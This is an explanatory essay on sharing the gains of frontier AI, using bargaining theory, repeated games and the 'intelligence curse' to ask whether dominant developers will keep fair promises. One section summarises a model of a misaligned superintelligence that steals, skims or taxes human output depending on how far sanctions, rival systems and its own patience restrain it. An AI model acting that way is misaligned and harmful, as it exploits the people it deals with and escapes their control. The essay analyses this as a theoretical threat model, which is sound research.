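# Fair sharing of frontier AI benefits, and whether reputation can discipline dominant developers

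## The gains from AI, who holds them and what a fair share could mean

AI benefit sharing is the deliberate transfer of gains from artificial intelligence to people and countries that the market would reach late or not at all. It is an issue because a handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable general-purpose systems (the "frontier"), while almost everyone else pays to use them. The gains include profits, cheaper services, scientific results and, for governments, leverage over other governments. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), treats benefit sharing as a question of which countries get access to AI's economic and social benefits, and how fast. The same questions come up within countries, between developers and the workers,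 authors and towns they rely on.

Debates about benefit sharing often confuse whether a division is fair with whether it would last. A fair division can still collapse if the stronger side has no reason to keep to it.

### What each party brings and could withhold

| Party | What it brings | What it could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Models, research staff, the running service | Access to any system they host, at short notice |
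| Chip and cloud suppliers | Processors, the machines that make them, data centres | Deliveries and computing time |
| Home states | Law, public research money, education, power grids | Export licences, public contracts, permission to operate |
| Other states | Customers, minerals, graduates, links in the chip supply chain | Market entry, exports, diplomatic support |
| Users | Fees, feedback, data from use | Their custom, if a rival is good enough |
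| Workers | Research, data labelling, mining, construction | Labour, as long as software cannot replace it |
| Authors | Text, images, code | New work and licences to copy it |
| Host towns | Land, water, room on the local grid | Permits, mostly before construction starts |

Many people who contributed to AI have little leverage over it. Writers supplied much of what language models learned from, yet a writer who objects today can withhold only future work and the right to copy existing work, while models already trained on that work keep running. The miner and the schoolteacher have even less leverage. The industry could not exist without people like them, but no single miner or teacher could noticeably slow it.

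The parties best placed to bargain control steps in the AI supply chain where there are few alternatives. Dennis and colleagues point to ASML, the Dutch maker of the lithography machines that print circuits on silicon, and to Nvidia in the design of advanced chips. Some governments hold similar positions. The United States had to coordinate with Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to restrict the flow of chip technology to China. A large market can also give a country bargaining power, though few countries have either advantage. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) suggest that India might bargain on its own terms, since it was then OpenAI's second-largest market and an important growth market for Google.

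A *dominant party* here is the side of a bargain that loses little if the deal ends. A *weaker partner* loses a lot if the deal ends and cannot punish the other side without considerable loss to itself. Both terms describe a position in a particular relationship, so a developer that dominates its users and most governments may still be the weaker partner when it deals with its chip supplier or with the government that licenses its exports.

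### What there is to share, and why anyone would share it

Dennis and colleagues sort the possibilities by stage of production: the resources used to build AI, access to finished systems, and the money those systems earn.

Development resources are computing power, technical staff, data and knowledge of training methods. Governments could pool computers and grant time on them, much as European states pooled money for the particle physics laboratory CERN, or they could buy cloud computing credits for poorer countries. Cloud credits are easy to start and scale up, but they are also easy to withdraw, which makes them a poor foundation for a national industry. These resources also depend on one another. A country needs engineers to make much use of chips, and engineers tend to leave if there are no chips to work with. Dennis and colleagues cite one count in which only about a fifth of the AI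 researchers who trained in India were still there in 2022.

Access means using an AI system that someone else has built. People can get it through an app, through a programming interface (an API) that connects their own software to the model, or by downloading the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it learned in training. Price is one obstacle. In January 2025 ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month worldwide, so a year's subscription came to a fifth or more of average yearly income in a low-income country. Companies could charge less in poorer places, as Netflix and Microsoft do, though customers in rich countries might then disguise their location to pay less. Governments could also subsidise access, though they would probably favour their own companies' products. Nobody can take back downloaded weights, unlike access through an app or API, which gives recipients security but worries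 people who fear misuse.

Money is the most flexible benefit to share, because recipients can spend it on AI or on something they need more. It could come from companies, for instance through a windfall clause, which is a binding promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. It could also come from taxes and bigger aid budgets, or from a public fund that buys shares in AI companies and pays out the dividends. The record of foreign aid gives some reason to doubt the tax route. The United Nations target for aid is 0.7 per cent of national income, and in 2023 only five of 31 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich states, exceeded it.

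Dennis and colleagues describe three motives for sharing the benefits of AI. The first is growth, which means speeding up development in poorer countries and compensating people whose work AI takes over. The second is self-determination, because countries want to build, adapt and regulate AI themselves without relying on foreign suppliers. The third is geopolitical, because the giver hopes to gain allies, customers and support for its rules.

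The motives for sharing conflict. A country seeking self-determination wants its own engineers and data centres, while a donor seeking influence may well prefer a dependent customer. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, a scheme for climate projects in developing countries, many technology transfers came with restrictive intellectual-property clauses that made it hard for recipients to adapt the technology. Wiaterek and Snoeij expect AI sharing in its current form to entrench American and Chinese power.

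Recipients might still welcome some forms of geopolitically motivated sharing. Leading states could offer access in return for adherence to safety standards, on the model of "Atoms for Peace", the American programme that promoted civilian nuclear technology while trying to contain its dangers. They could also promise rivals a part of the gains, so that losing a race to build advanced AI would be less frightening and the race less reckless. However, some models of AI competition imply that a lagging state has more reason to race if it receives technology that brings it within reach of the lead. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), a later scheme shaped by this kind of concern, makes the containment of dangerous capabilities one of its three pillars, alongside redistribution and technology transfer.

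Dennis and colleagues take seriously the objection that deliberate efforts to share the gains may be unnecessary because markets could spread them unaided. By the time they wrote, people in more than 150 countries had downloaded open models such as Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times, and prices were falling quickly. Moderate monthly use of a leading model through its API (a million tokens, or word fragments, in each direction) cost about $18, roughly 9 per cent of monthly output per person in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia. This was a real barrier in early 2025, but it was shrinking. Most people also do not need to build a model to benefit from one.

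The objection is a good one when applied to the use of AI, at least for people who are online (about a third of the world's population was not). It is much weaker against the case for sharing money or control, because falling prices give customers a cheaper service but no part of the company. Several economists take seriously the possibility that a country could have excellent chatbots and still lose the export industries that depended on its low wages. Governments also already intervene in the market, for example by using export controls to decide which countries may buy the best chips.

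### Why everyone might have a claim

Even if markets leave many people with little, it takes a further argument to show that anyone owes them more. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that every person, whether or not they contributed, is entitled to benefit materially from technologies that are both transformative and highly beneficial. Iason Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would have a duty to provide this benefit. The paper opens with two inventions. The Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, kept obstetric forceps secret for more than three generations to protect their business, while women and infants died for lack of them. Volvo let every carmaker use its three-point seat belt without paying royalties.

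Gabriel and Kasirzadeh offer five arguments from different moral starting points, so that somebody who rejects one may still accept another.

The argument from human rights begins with basic needs such as food, health, shelter and schooling. If AI becomes the best feasible way to meet them, people whose needs go unmet have a claim on it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept the main difficulty, which is that this claim ends once the needs are met. Critics can also object that human rights bind states, not companies. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that when states fail, the duty passes to whoever can help.

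The argument from beneficence has no such limit. It holds that anyone who can do something extraordinarily good at little cost ought to do it, and that the owners of a powerful technology can. But frontier AI is enormously expensive to build, so the cost may not be small. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that cost should be judged relative to the good it achieves. This is probably the weakest of their replies, since a duty that grows with the size of the benefit, whatever the sacrifice, comes close to the demanding form of consequentialism they wanted to avoid. A narrower version that applies only once a model exists is easier to defend, because serving one more person then costs little.

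The next argument is based on luck. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a high-income country, and no child chooses where to be born. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh hold that fortunate people should help to correct this, and that technology is an unusually powerful way to do so. Libertarians in the tradition of the philosopher Robert Nozick accept that the situation is unlucky, perhaps even unfair, but deny that it creates an enforceable duty for people who did not cause it. This disagreement is basic, as Gabriel and Kasirzadeh more or less acknowledge. They advise defenders of the argument to stand by it and to add other grounds.

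The "tree of knowledge" argument fits AI most closely. Developers build on centuries of mathematics and science, and on the present work of teachers, miners, public laboratories and everyone who writes online. On this argument, those who draw on a common stock should give something back, and those who contribute to it should receive something. Nozick objects that people owe nothing for a benefit they passively receive and never asked for. That seems right about a passer-by who enjoys the street lighting, but wrong about companies that collect public text on an industrial scale and sell what they make of it, which is roughly Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's answer. A harder problem is that some people, such as small children, have contributed nothing that anyone could trace. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that nobody can trace contributions in that much detail anyway, so paying everybody is the best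 practical course, but this leaves open whether people who contributed nothing are owed a share in principle.

Their last argument is about the world economy. Trade rules, property law and sanctions shape the lives of people who never agreed to them, so, like a state's laws, they need a justification those people could accept. The present rules fall far short of that standard. An opponent could object that principles of distributive justice apply only within a state, or that the governments that wrote the rules should repair them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that companies share the responsibility when they profit from unjust arrangements and have the power to offset them.

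The opposing view to all five is that the gains belong to those who took the risk. Investors could have lost their money, and engineers spent years on ideas that might have failed. If the models had never worked, no distant government would have offered to cover the losses. People also stop investing when they expect to lose the returns. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that large contributors may deserve larger returns and that investment needs a fair reward. But they reject an *exclusive* right, because it is hard to explain how one party's invention could oblige the rest of humanity to leave the result alone. They might have made more of the risks that advanced AI poses to people who never invested, which they mention only in a list of further arguments.

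Taken together, the five arguments make a fairly strong case that everyone is owed some share of the gains, but they don't establish how much. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude that "something significant is owed to all" and allow that ordinary market access can sometimes meet this obligation. A developer with a free version of its chatbot could therefore claim, without obvious bad faith, that it has already done what it owes.

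### Two rules that do give a number

Economists usually start instead with what the parties to a division can achieve together and apart. The *surplus* is the extra value two parties create by dealing with each other. *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) gives the example of a house sale. If the owner would accept at least £50,000 and the buyer would pay up to £70,000, a sale creates a surplus of £20,000, and the price determines how they split it. An *outside option* is what a party gets if either side walks away.

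Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, worked out what two rational and equally skilled bargainers should each expect. He set conditions for a reasonable solution. The parties should not settle for a deal if another would be better for both. If their situations are symmetrical, their gains should be too. And if they would choose a certain deal from a long list, they should still choose it from a shorter version of the list that includes it. The deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains, each measured from what that party would have without cooperation, is the only solution that meets these conditions for every bargaining problem.

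The rule simplifies when the parties bargain over money and each values an extra pound equally, however many it already has. Let V be the total they can earn together, and let a and b be their outside options. The first party's payoff x maximises (x − a)(V − x − b), which gives x = (V + a − b)/2. Each side therefore receives its outside option plus half of the surplus.

In a hypothetical case, a developer and a mid-sized country can together earn 100 a year from a medical service built on the country's health records. Without a deal, the developer would earn 60 by assigning the same engineers to other work, and the country would get 10 from an older system. The surplus from a deal is therefore 100 − 60 − 10 = 30. A fair bargain by Nash's standard gives each side half of this surplus, or 15, so the developer ends up with 75 and the country with 25. The developer gets three times as much as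 the country only because it would earn more without a deal.

If the developer's home government then blocks the older system with an export control, the country's outside option drops from 10 to 0. The surplus rises to 40, and the same rule gives the developer 80 and the country 20. The service is no better, and the country has lost 5 because the export control made its alternative worse. Yet the bargain looks more generous, since each side now gains 20 over its outside option instead of 15. Dennis and colleagues describe nearly the same manoeuvre when they warn that leading states could restrict trade in a technology and then offer to relax the restriction as a form of benefit sharing. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to situations in which threats play a role.

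Under the formula, the weaker side also gets more when its outside option improves. If the country could run a decent open-weight model on its own computers, giving it an outside option of 30, its payoff would rise to 35.

The calculation treats the outside option as what each party gets if talks fail. But in models where the parties bargain over time and either can quit at will, an outside option matters only if it beats what its owner would get by staying. If the parties are equally patient and have no income during the talks, each would get 50 before outside options are considered. The developer can credibly threaten to leave for 60, so it gets 60 and the country gets 40. The country's own option of 10 makes no difference, and neither would one of 30. Power still affects the split, though less strongly, and small improvements in a weak party's alternatives may not increase its share.

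Patience is another source of bargaining power. The *discount factor*, written δ, measures how much a party values the next period relative to this one, on a scale from 0 to 1. If δ is 0.9 per year, a payment of 100 next year is worth 90 today. In the standard model of haggling, the parties take turns making offers, and both lose from delay. If the developer's δ is 0.9 and the country's is 0.6, the developer gets 87 per cent of the surplus when it makes the first offer and 78 per cent when the country does. Muthoo applies this to trade talks, arguing that poverty makes a country eager to settle, so richer countries often get better terms.

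Nash's rule covers two parties, but AI involves many. The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s, divides a total among any number of contributors. Each contributor receives the amount by which the total rises when it joins the project, averaged over every possible order in which the contributors could join one at a time. This is the only rule that distributes the whole total, gives identical contributors equal shares, gives nothing to those who never add anything, and produces consistent results when separate projects are added together.

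Suppose a developer needs one archive of news articles to build a product worth 60, and two publishers own archives that would do equally well. The three parties can arrive in six orders, and in each order the party whose arrival makes the product possible gets credit for the full 60. In four of the orders, at least one publisher arrives before the developer, so the developer gets the credit. In the other two, the developer arrives first and the next publisher to arrive gets the credit, so each publisher gets it once. On average, the developer receives 40 and each publisher 10. If the publishers negotiate as one, there are only two parties, both indispensable, and each receives 30. With nine separate publishers, the developer would receive 54 and each publisher about 0.67.

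So the Shapley value gives little to anyone who is easy to replace, even though it seems to reward merit. The publishers do better if their archives add to each other. When each archive contributes a separate 30, the developer gets 30 and each publisher gets 15. Which case better describes language models is a hard question about data. A single novel probably makes no measurable difference to a large model, while all novels together may matter a great deal. Applying the rule properly would require knowing what the model would be worth without every possible combination of its contributors, which nobody knows.

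Both rules also leave out the people Gabriel and Kasirzadeh most want to include. A person who has added nothing gets a Shapley value of zero, and a country with nothing to offer or withhold has no part in Nash's bargaining.

The political philosopher John Rawls thought that a theory of justice should not start from bargaining strength. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) explains that Rawls measured fair terms of cooperation from a benchmark of equal division. Rawls contrasted this with mere mutual advantage, where each person only has to do better than in their present or expected situation. Nash's rule is mutual advantage in this sense. *Justice as Optimific Bargaining*, an attempt to answer Rawls within Nash's framework, has the parties choose their fallback positions as rights, so that neither bargains from a position of strength.

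In the health-records example, an equal-division benchmark gives each side 50. But the developer can earn 60 elsewhere and will leave rather than accept 50, so the country can get at most 40 by free agreement. To get more, it needs something that changes the developer's alternatives, such as a law, a strong rival, or a group of countries that all insist on the same terms. Equal rights would also work if someone had the power to guarantee them.

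### Agreeing on a share and enforcing it

The analysis so far assumes, as Nash did, that the parties keep their agreements. This is reasonable where courts work. A *contract* is a promise that an outside authority, usually a court, can enforce by making a party keep it or pay for breaking it. Such an authority is often weak or missing between a company and a foreign government, or between two governments. Dennis and colleagues expect poorer countries to be sceptical of promised benefits for this reason, and the missed aid target suggests that their scepticism would be justified.

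A broken promise can also leave the weaker partner worse off than no promise would have. Suppose the country accepts its 25, moves its hospitals onto the new service and scraps the old one. Its outside option is now 0. If the developer reopens the terms a year later, the country gets only 20 under Nash's rule. Its share falls this time because it depends on the service, not because a government imposed an export control.

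Where no court can enforce the bargain, the parties must have their own reasons to keep it. *Repeated dealing* means that the same parties meet again, so each can respond to how the other behaved last time. If the developer cheats, the country might refuse to renew the agreement or withhold next year's records. The strength of that threat depends on the developer's discount factor and on how much it would lose if the relationship ended. *Reputation* is what third parties know or believe about a party's past conduct, and act on. It matters most when other countries hear that the developer cheated and change their own dealings with it. A *collective boycott* occurs when many of them withdraw together.

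The *enforceable share* is the largest share that a dominant party will keep giving for such reasons. The developer in the example loses little when one mid-sized country withdraws, so the enforceable share may be well below the 25 under Nash's rule, and even further below an equal division.

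## Theory of repeated dealing between a strong and a weak party

When no court can enforce a bargain, a strong party that cares only about its own income can either pay its partner every period or keep everything once and then do without the partner. The enforceable share is the payment at which both options are worth the same to the strong party.

### How much a strong party will go on paying

Suppose a deal yields 100 a year. The dominant party receives the money first and owes its partner an amount s. If it keeps all 100, the partner withdraws for good, and from the next year the dominant party gets only its outside option, d.

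A dominant party that always pays keeps 100 − s a year. An income that continues for ever is worth the yearly amount divided by (1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor, so paying is worth (100 − s)/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth 100 at once plus d in every later year, which comes to 100 + δd/(1 − δ). Paying is at least as good as cheating when

(100 − s)/(1 − δ) ≥ 100 + δd/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and collecting terms gives

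s ≤ δ(100 − d).

With δ = 0.9 and d = 20, the dominant party will pay up to 72 a year. At 72 it is indifferent, because paying leaves it 28 a year, while cheating brings 100 at once and then 20 a year. Both have a present value of 280. If d is 90, it will pay no more than 9. An equal split lasts only if d is below about 44.

| Outside option d | Enforceable share at δ = 0.5 | At δ = 0.9 | At δ = 0.99 |
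|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 90 | 99 |
| 20 | 40 | 72 | 79 |
| 60 | 20 | 36 | 40 |
| 90 | 5 | 9 | 10 |

Patience raises the enforceable share, but the dominant party will never pay more than 100 − d per cent of the yield, where d is its outside option. Smaller, more frequent payments have a similar effect to patience, because a party that cheats under monthly payment can seize only a month's yield instead of a year's. With d = 20 and the same yearly discounting, moving from yearly to monthly payment raises the enforceable share from 72 to about 79 per cent of the yield, just below the ceiling of 80.

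In the health-records example, the developer could earn 60 elsewhere, so at δ = 0.9 it would keep paying up to 36. That is enough for the 25 that Nash's rule gives the country, but not for an equal split of 50. A developer with δ below 0.625 would not keep paying even the 25. If the weaker partner has no outside option, Nash's rule gives it (100 − d)/2, and any dominant party with δ of at least 0.5 will keep to that, however high d is. A reasonably patient developer can therefore be trusted to keep a bargain that reflects its strength. Promises more generous than its strength requires are at risk, and most proposals for fair sharing ask for such promises.

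The calculation also assumes that a cheated partner never comes back. A country whose hospitals cannot run without the service might return within a year. If the developer expects that, it expects to lose only one year of the relationship by cheating, and with d = 20 and δ = 0.9 the enforceable share drops from 72 to about 38. If the country can stay away for three years, the share is about 57.

### What the folk theorem promises

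The *folk theorem* is the general result behind such calculations, and it got its name because game theorists knew it long before anyone published it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a version for players who value the future less than the present. They define a player's reservation value as the lowest payoff to which the others can hold it when it responds as well as it can. Any feasible division that gives every player more than its reservation value can last, provided the players are patient enough. (With three or more players, the proof needs an extra technical condition.)

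This result is encouraging for weak parties only up to a point. Suppose the benefits total 100. If the developer's reservation value is 20 and the country's is 10, any share for the country between 10 and 80 can last. That range includes both an equal split and a share of 11, and the theorem favours neither. If the developer's reservation value is 90, the country cannot get more than 10, because nobody can push the developer below 90.

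Punishment must also be worth carrying out. In Fudenberg and Maskin's proof for two players, each side answers a breach by holding the other to its reservation value for a limited time, and then cooperation resumes. If a player fails to carry out the punishment, it starts again. A threat to stop dealing is more credible, because a partner that expects more cheating has no reason to stay. But both sides would gain from starting over, and a developer that knows this may not take the threat very seriously.

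Cooperation also requires that the end of the relationship be uncertain. If both players know which round of a prisoner's dilemma is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it. The threat to withhold cooperation in that round therefore can't deter defection in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin show that even when the last round is known, a small chance that one player is "irrational" in the right way can restore cooperation.

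Models in which repetition produces fairness tend to give the strong side a lot to lose. *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game* (Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty, 2026) studies a game in which one player offers either half of a sum or very little, and the other decides how much to demand. If the offer falls short of the demand, both get nothing. In a single round, the unfair split is the evolutionarily stable one. Over repeated rounds, fair splits can resist unfair newcomers, for instance when both sides copy their partner's last move. Past a critical expected length, however, acceptors who copy no longer protect fairness, and offerers have to face acceptors who always insist on half. A refusal in this game leaves the offerer with nothing, whereas a leading developer that loses one customer country still has its other customers.

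### Promises that depend on the relationship

A *relational contract* is an agreement that the parties keep because they value what they will earn together in the future. Levin (2003) found in *Relational Incentive Contracts* that the best such contract can often keep the same terms in every period, but that the need for self-enforcement limits how much the parties can promise each other.

In the example here, the condition for paying can be rewritten as

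s ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × (100 − s − d).

The left side is the payment due today. The bracket (100 − s − d) is what the dominant party would lose in each later year if it cheated, and at δ = 0.9 the multiplier in front of it is 9. With an equal split and d = 20, the dominant party would save 50 by cheating and lose 30 a year, worth 270, so the promise is very safe. With d = 45 it would lose only 5 a year, worth 45, so the promise fails. A larger share is also harder to enforce, since it increases what the dominant party saves by cheating and reduces what it loses afterwards.

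All this assumes that the partner knows d. *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (Halac, 2012) examines what happens when only one side knows how well it could do alone. If the informed side sets the terms, it wants to understate its outside option so that the other side believes its promises and works hard, and then to break those promises. If the uninformed side sets the terms, the informed side wants to overstate its outside option to keep more of the surplus.

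Both temptations are easy to imagine in AI, where a developer knows far more than its partners about its next model. A country that believes d is 20 would reasonably rely on a promise of 50. If d is actually 90, the developer will pay at most 9, and the country will find out when the payment falls short.

### Thompson's four restraints on a much stronger party

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, applies this reasoning to an extreme case, a misaligned artificial superintelligence (ASI) that is far more capable than people and gives no weight to their welfare. The analysis applies to companies only by analogy, since companies answer to courts and employ people who may care how they treat others. But Thompson separates several restraints on a strong party that discussions of AI often treat as one, and removes them one at a time.

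The ASI in the model wants zinc, which it can either buy from people or steal. At the start, people can still punish theft through their government, with fines or limits on electricity and computing power. They will do so only if the punishment harms them less than the theft does. If a theft does them 30 units of harm and a sanction would do them 20, the threat is credible and the ASI buys its zinc. If the sanction would do them 40, they put up with the theft, so the ASI steals. A government that runs its hospitals on a developer's systems could face the same problem if the developer broke a promise, because cutting the developer off might do more damage than the broken promise did.

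Thompson then supposes that the ASI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, to which people can move part of their production. The ASI can still take everything once, which brings it S. It can also "skim", taking a smaller amount T each year and leaving enough that people stay. If it steals, people flee, and it gets only s a year afterwards. (Thompson's s is what the ASI falls back on, so it plays the part of d above and has nothing to do with a share owed.) Skimming is at least as good as stealing when

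δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 20, the condition becomes 80δ ≥ 60, so the ASI skims if δ is at least 0.75. If it could skim only 30 without driving people away, δ would have to be at least 0.875.

This inequality is the enforceable-share condition in different notation. If the ASI skims T, people keep 100 − T, and rearranging gives 100 − T ≤ δ(100 − s). At δ = 0.9 and a fallback of s = 20, the ASI would accept leaving people up to 72, the same figure as before. It has no reason to leave that much if people would stay for less.

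In the next version, people cannot flee, perhaps because a single ASI has no serious rival. Thompson borrows the economist Mancur Olson's idea of an *encompassing interest*. A ruler who expects to keep taxing a population loses income if the population becomes poor, so a patient ruler takes less than everything. The algebra is the same, except that s is now low because people who have lost everything stop producing much. Thompson expects an ASI to be patient, since it has no natural lifespan, and warns that attempts to build short-sighted AI systems could backfire by making them greedier. The argument from patience applies poorly to companies, because a developer in a close race, with investors to satisfy and a real chance of falling behind, may care far more about the next year than about the next twenty.

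The ASI doesn't trade fairly in either case. Thompson ranks its payoffs S > T > s > E, where E is what it gets from buying at the market price. It always gains more by skimming or taxing than by paying, and people put up with it, so patience can lead it to take less than everything but never to trade honestly. Thompson accepts the implication that a patient slave-owner would feed, educate and care for the people it owned if that increased their output. Fierce competition between ASIs might lower T a lot, but the model takes T as given, so it doesn't show how far T would fall.

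In the last version, the ASI has only one opportunity to take from people, and it will steal anything they have already produced for sale. People therefore produce only enough to live on and offer to make more if the ASI pays in advance. Thompson takes this from work by the economist Peter Leeson on bandits and traders in precolonial west central Africa. The ASI has to wait for its zinc, so the deal is worth βE to it, where E is the value of the trade and β is the ASI's discount factor over the wait. Ignoring people and using its resources elsewhere is worth I, so it pays in advance if β ≥ I/E. If trade is worth 50 and the alternative 40, β has to be at least 0.8.

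In the model's ranking, this case is better for people than being taxed, because they receive the full payoff from trade, though Thompson presents it as the bleakest. It may also be the most useful case for weak partners of AI companies. A country, for example, can ask for money or downloaded model weights before it releases next year's health records. Asking first works only for things that do not exist yet or that the owner can still withhold, so it does little for an author whose books are already in the training data or a town where the data centre is already built.

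Thompson concludes that complete predation happens only if enforcement, exit and patience all fail together. This is a fair reading of the model and a reasonable response to anyone who thinks that great power alone guarantees disaster. But it does little to show that benefits will be shared fairly, because people can avoid disaster and still receive very little.

### When AI makes partners replaceable

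All of these restraints except sanctions depend on the weaker side producing something the stronger side would miss. Thompson defends this assumption with comparative advantage. Even if an ASI is better than people at everything, its time may be worth more on other tasks, so it still gains by leaving some work to them. The size of that gain is a separate question.

If AI can do a partner's work, the partner's withdrawal does the other party little harm. Suppose a company earns 100 a year with its staff and would earn 20 without them. At δ = 0.9, the staff can enforce a share of 72. If software takes over most of their tasks and the company could earn 90 without them, the share they can enforce falls to 9. The same applies to a chip supplier whose designs a developer learns to replace, or to a state whose main contribution was its engineers.

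The weaker party could still end up richer in absolute terms. If AI raises the yield from 100 to 1,000 and the company could earn 900 alone, the enforceable share is 0.9 × 100 = 90, compared with 72 before. The weaker party's percentage of the total falls from 72 to 9. This counts as a loss if fairness is about shares and influence rather than living standards.

AI could also make some partners harder to replace. A larger AI industry needs more land, electricity and chips, and whoever controls these may gain leverage. Improving the weaker partner's own alternatives, for example with an open model, raises the least it will accept but doesn't change the developer's outside option, d, or the enforceable share. If the developer's outside option is 60 and the country's rises to 38, a deal would still create a surplus of 2. But at δ = 0.9 the developer will pay no more than 36, so the deal fails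 unless a third party can enforce it.

### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine extend this reasoning from single bargains to whole societies in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays from 2025. They argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money, as workers and taxpayers, and because they affect whether the powerful stay in power. Schools, roads and courts make workers more productive, so a state that lives on income tax has a reason to provide them. Once AI does the work, that reason disappears. Laine made the central claim earlier, in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, where AGI means AI that can do essentially all human work.

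Drago and Laine compare the effect of AI to the *resource curse*, in which countries rich in oil or minerals tend to grow more slowly and stay poorer than countries with more varied economies. A government funded by oil needs a port and some engineers, but not an educated population to tax. They think AI would be worse than oil because it doesn't run out, keeps improving, and could replace soldiers and officials as well as workers. They suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia.

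Drago and Laine answer the objection that parents will always want human teachers by arguing that schools would still need funding. They accept that people may keep physical jobs until robots improve.

Not all resource-rich countries fare badly. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births. Infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers who face a credible threat of revolt build welfare states to stay in power. On this account, Omanis could have leverage over their ruler without being productive, because he had reason to fear a revolt.

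Norway shared its oil wealth without any such threat. Its public fund holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each inhabitant. But Norway was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

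One reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that countries such as Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove anything about institutions. That criticism is fair, though Drago and Laine can point to a large literature on how sources of revenue shape a state. Another reader thought the economic effects were too weak and slow to matter much compared with AI-enabled coups, propaganda and lobbying. Drago and Laine answered that coups and lobbying become easier once people have lost their economic role, but agreed that propaganda is a large and different problem, which their essays address only in passing.

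The more serious reply is that people have leverage as voters. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a 2026 essay, predicts that voters shut out of a boom will be furious and may prevent it from arriving. Jacobs and Zamparelli (2025) reach a related conclusion with a formal model in *Towards a Political Economy of Automation*. In their model, if wealth is more concentrated than labour, one person, one vote leads to less automation than a competitive market would produce, while one dollar, one vote may lead to too much. Both effects grow stronger as wealth becomes more concentrated. A democracy could therefore slow the automation that makes its citizens replaceable.

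This reply works only if voting remains effective. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that as AI replaces human labour and thought, it can weaken both explicit controls, such as voting and consumer choice, and the more implicit influence people have because institutions need them. The record of oil states is somewhat reassuring for democracies, but every oil state has still needed human soldiers and officials.

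Revolt was the last resort in Oman, but *Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that workers could rely on it under automation. In its model, automation shifts income from workers to the owners of capital, and workers can try to seize that capital by revolting. Individual firms ignore the effect of their own automation on unrest, so they automate more than owners as a group would like. A state that acts for the owners can limit automation, pay workers off with public services, or repress them. Repression costs a fixed share of output at any level of automation, while paying workers off costs more as automation advances, because workers are more tempted to revolt as their share of income shrinks.

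If repression costs 15 per cent of output, and the transfers needed to keep the peace rise from 5 to 25 per cent as automation spreads, a state will share at first and later switch to force. Acemoglu and colleagues find that their model economy ends in repression unless repression is very costly or the threat of revolt is very weak. A stronger threat makes repression more likely because it costs more to buy off. In an extension that starts from democracy, the growth of capital eventually leads its owners to support a coup.

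The model's outcome is bleak partly because it assumes a state that serves only the owners of capital. Acemoglu and colleagues note that the Mexican state repressed miners who feared displacement, but American authorities responded to the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943 by finding new ways to compensate workers. Still, the model shows a problem with the simple calculation, which treats d as fixed. A dominant party can spend money to make itself harder to hurt, and it will do so when that costs less than sharing.

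### Promises made before a leap in capability

Outside options can also change quickly, and both sides may see the change coming. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why rational states fight when war is costly and some settlement would almost always suit both sides better. He found two main reasons. States have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it, and they may be unable to commit to a settlement that one of them will later want to break. Powell (2006) traced several kinds of commitment problem to the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in the distribution of power.

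The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this to states racing to build superintelligence. In its example, Strongland has an 80 per cent chance of beating Weakville in a war. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and a war would cost each side 10. Strongland then expects 70 from fighting and Weakville 10, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives Strongland between 70 and 90. If a new weapon raises Strongland's chance to 99 per cent, it expects 89 from fighting and will no longer honour a division that gives it 80. Weakville can foresee this and might prefer to fight before the weapon is ready. The essay concludes that the risk of pre-emptive war is significant.

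The enforceable share behaves in the same way. Suppose a developer's outside option is 20 now, and everyone knows that a new model will raise it to 90 from the fourth year. Each year, the developer will pay at most δ(100 − d), where d is its outside option in the following year, because it would first lose from the partner's withdrawal then. At δ = 0.9, the limit is 72 in the first two years and 9 from the third year onwards. A promise to pay 50 a year therefore fails in the third year, one year before the new model arrives.

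Larger early payments can make up only part of the loss. If the developer pays the most it can credibly promise, 72 a year for two years and 9 a year after that, a partner with the same discount factor receives a total worth about 210 today, compared with 500 from a permanent equal split.

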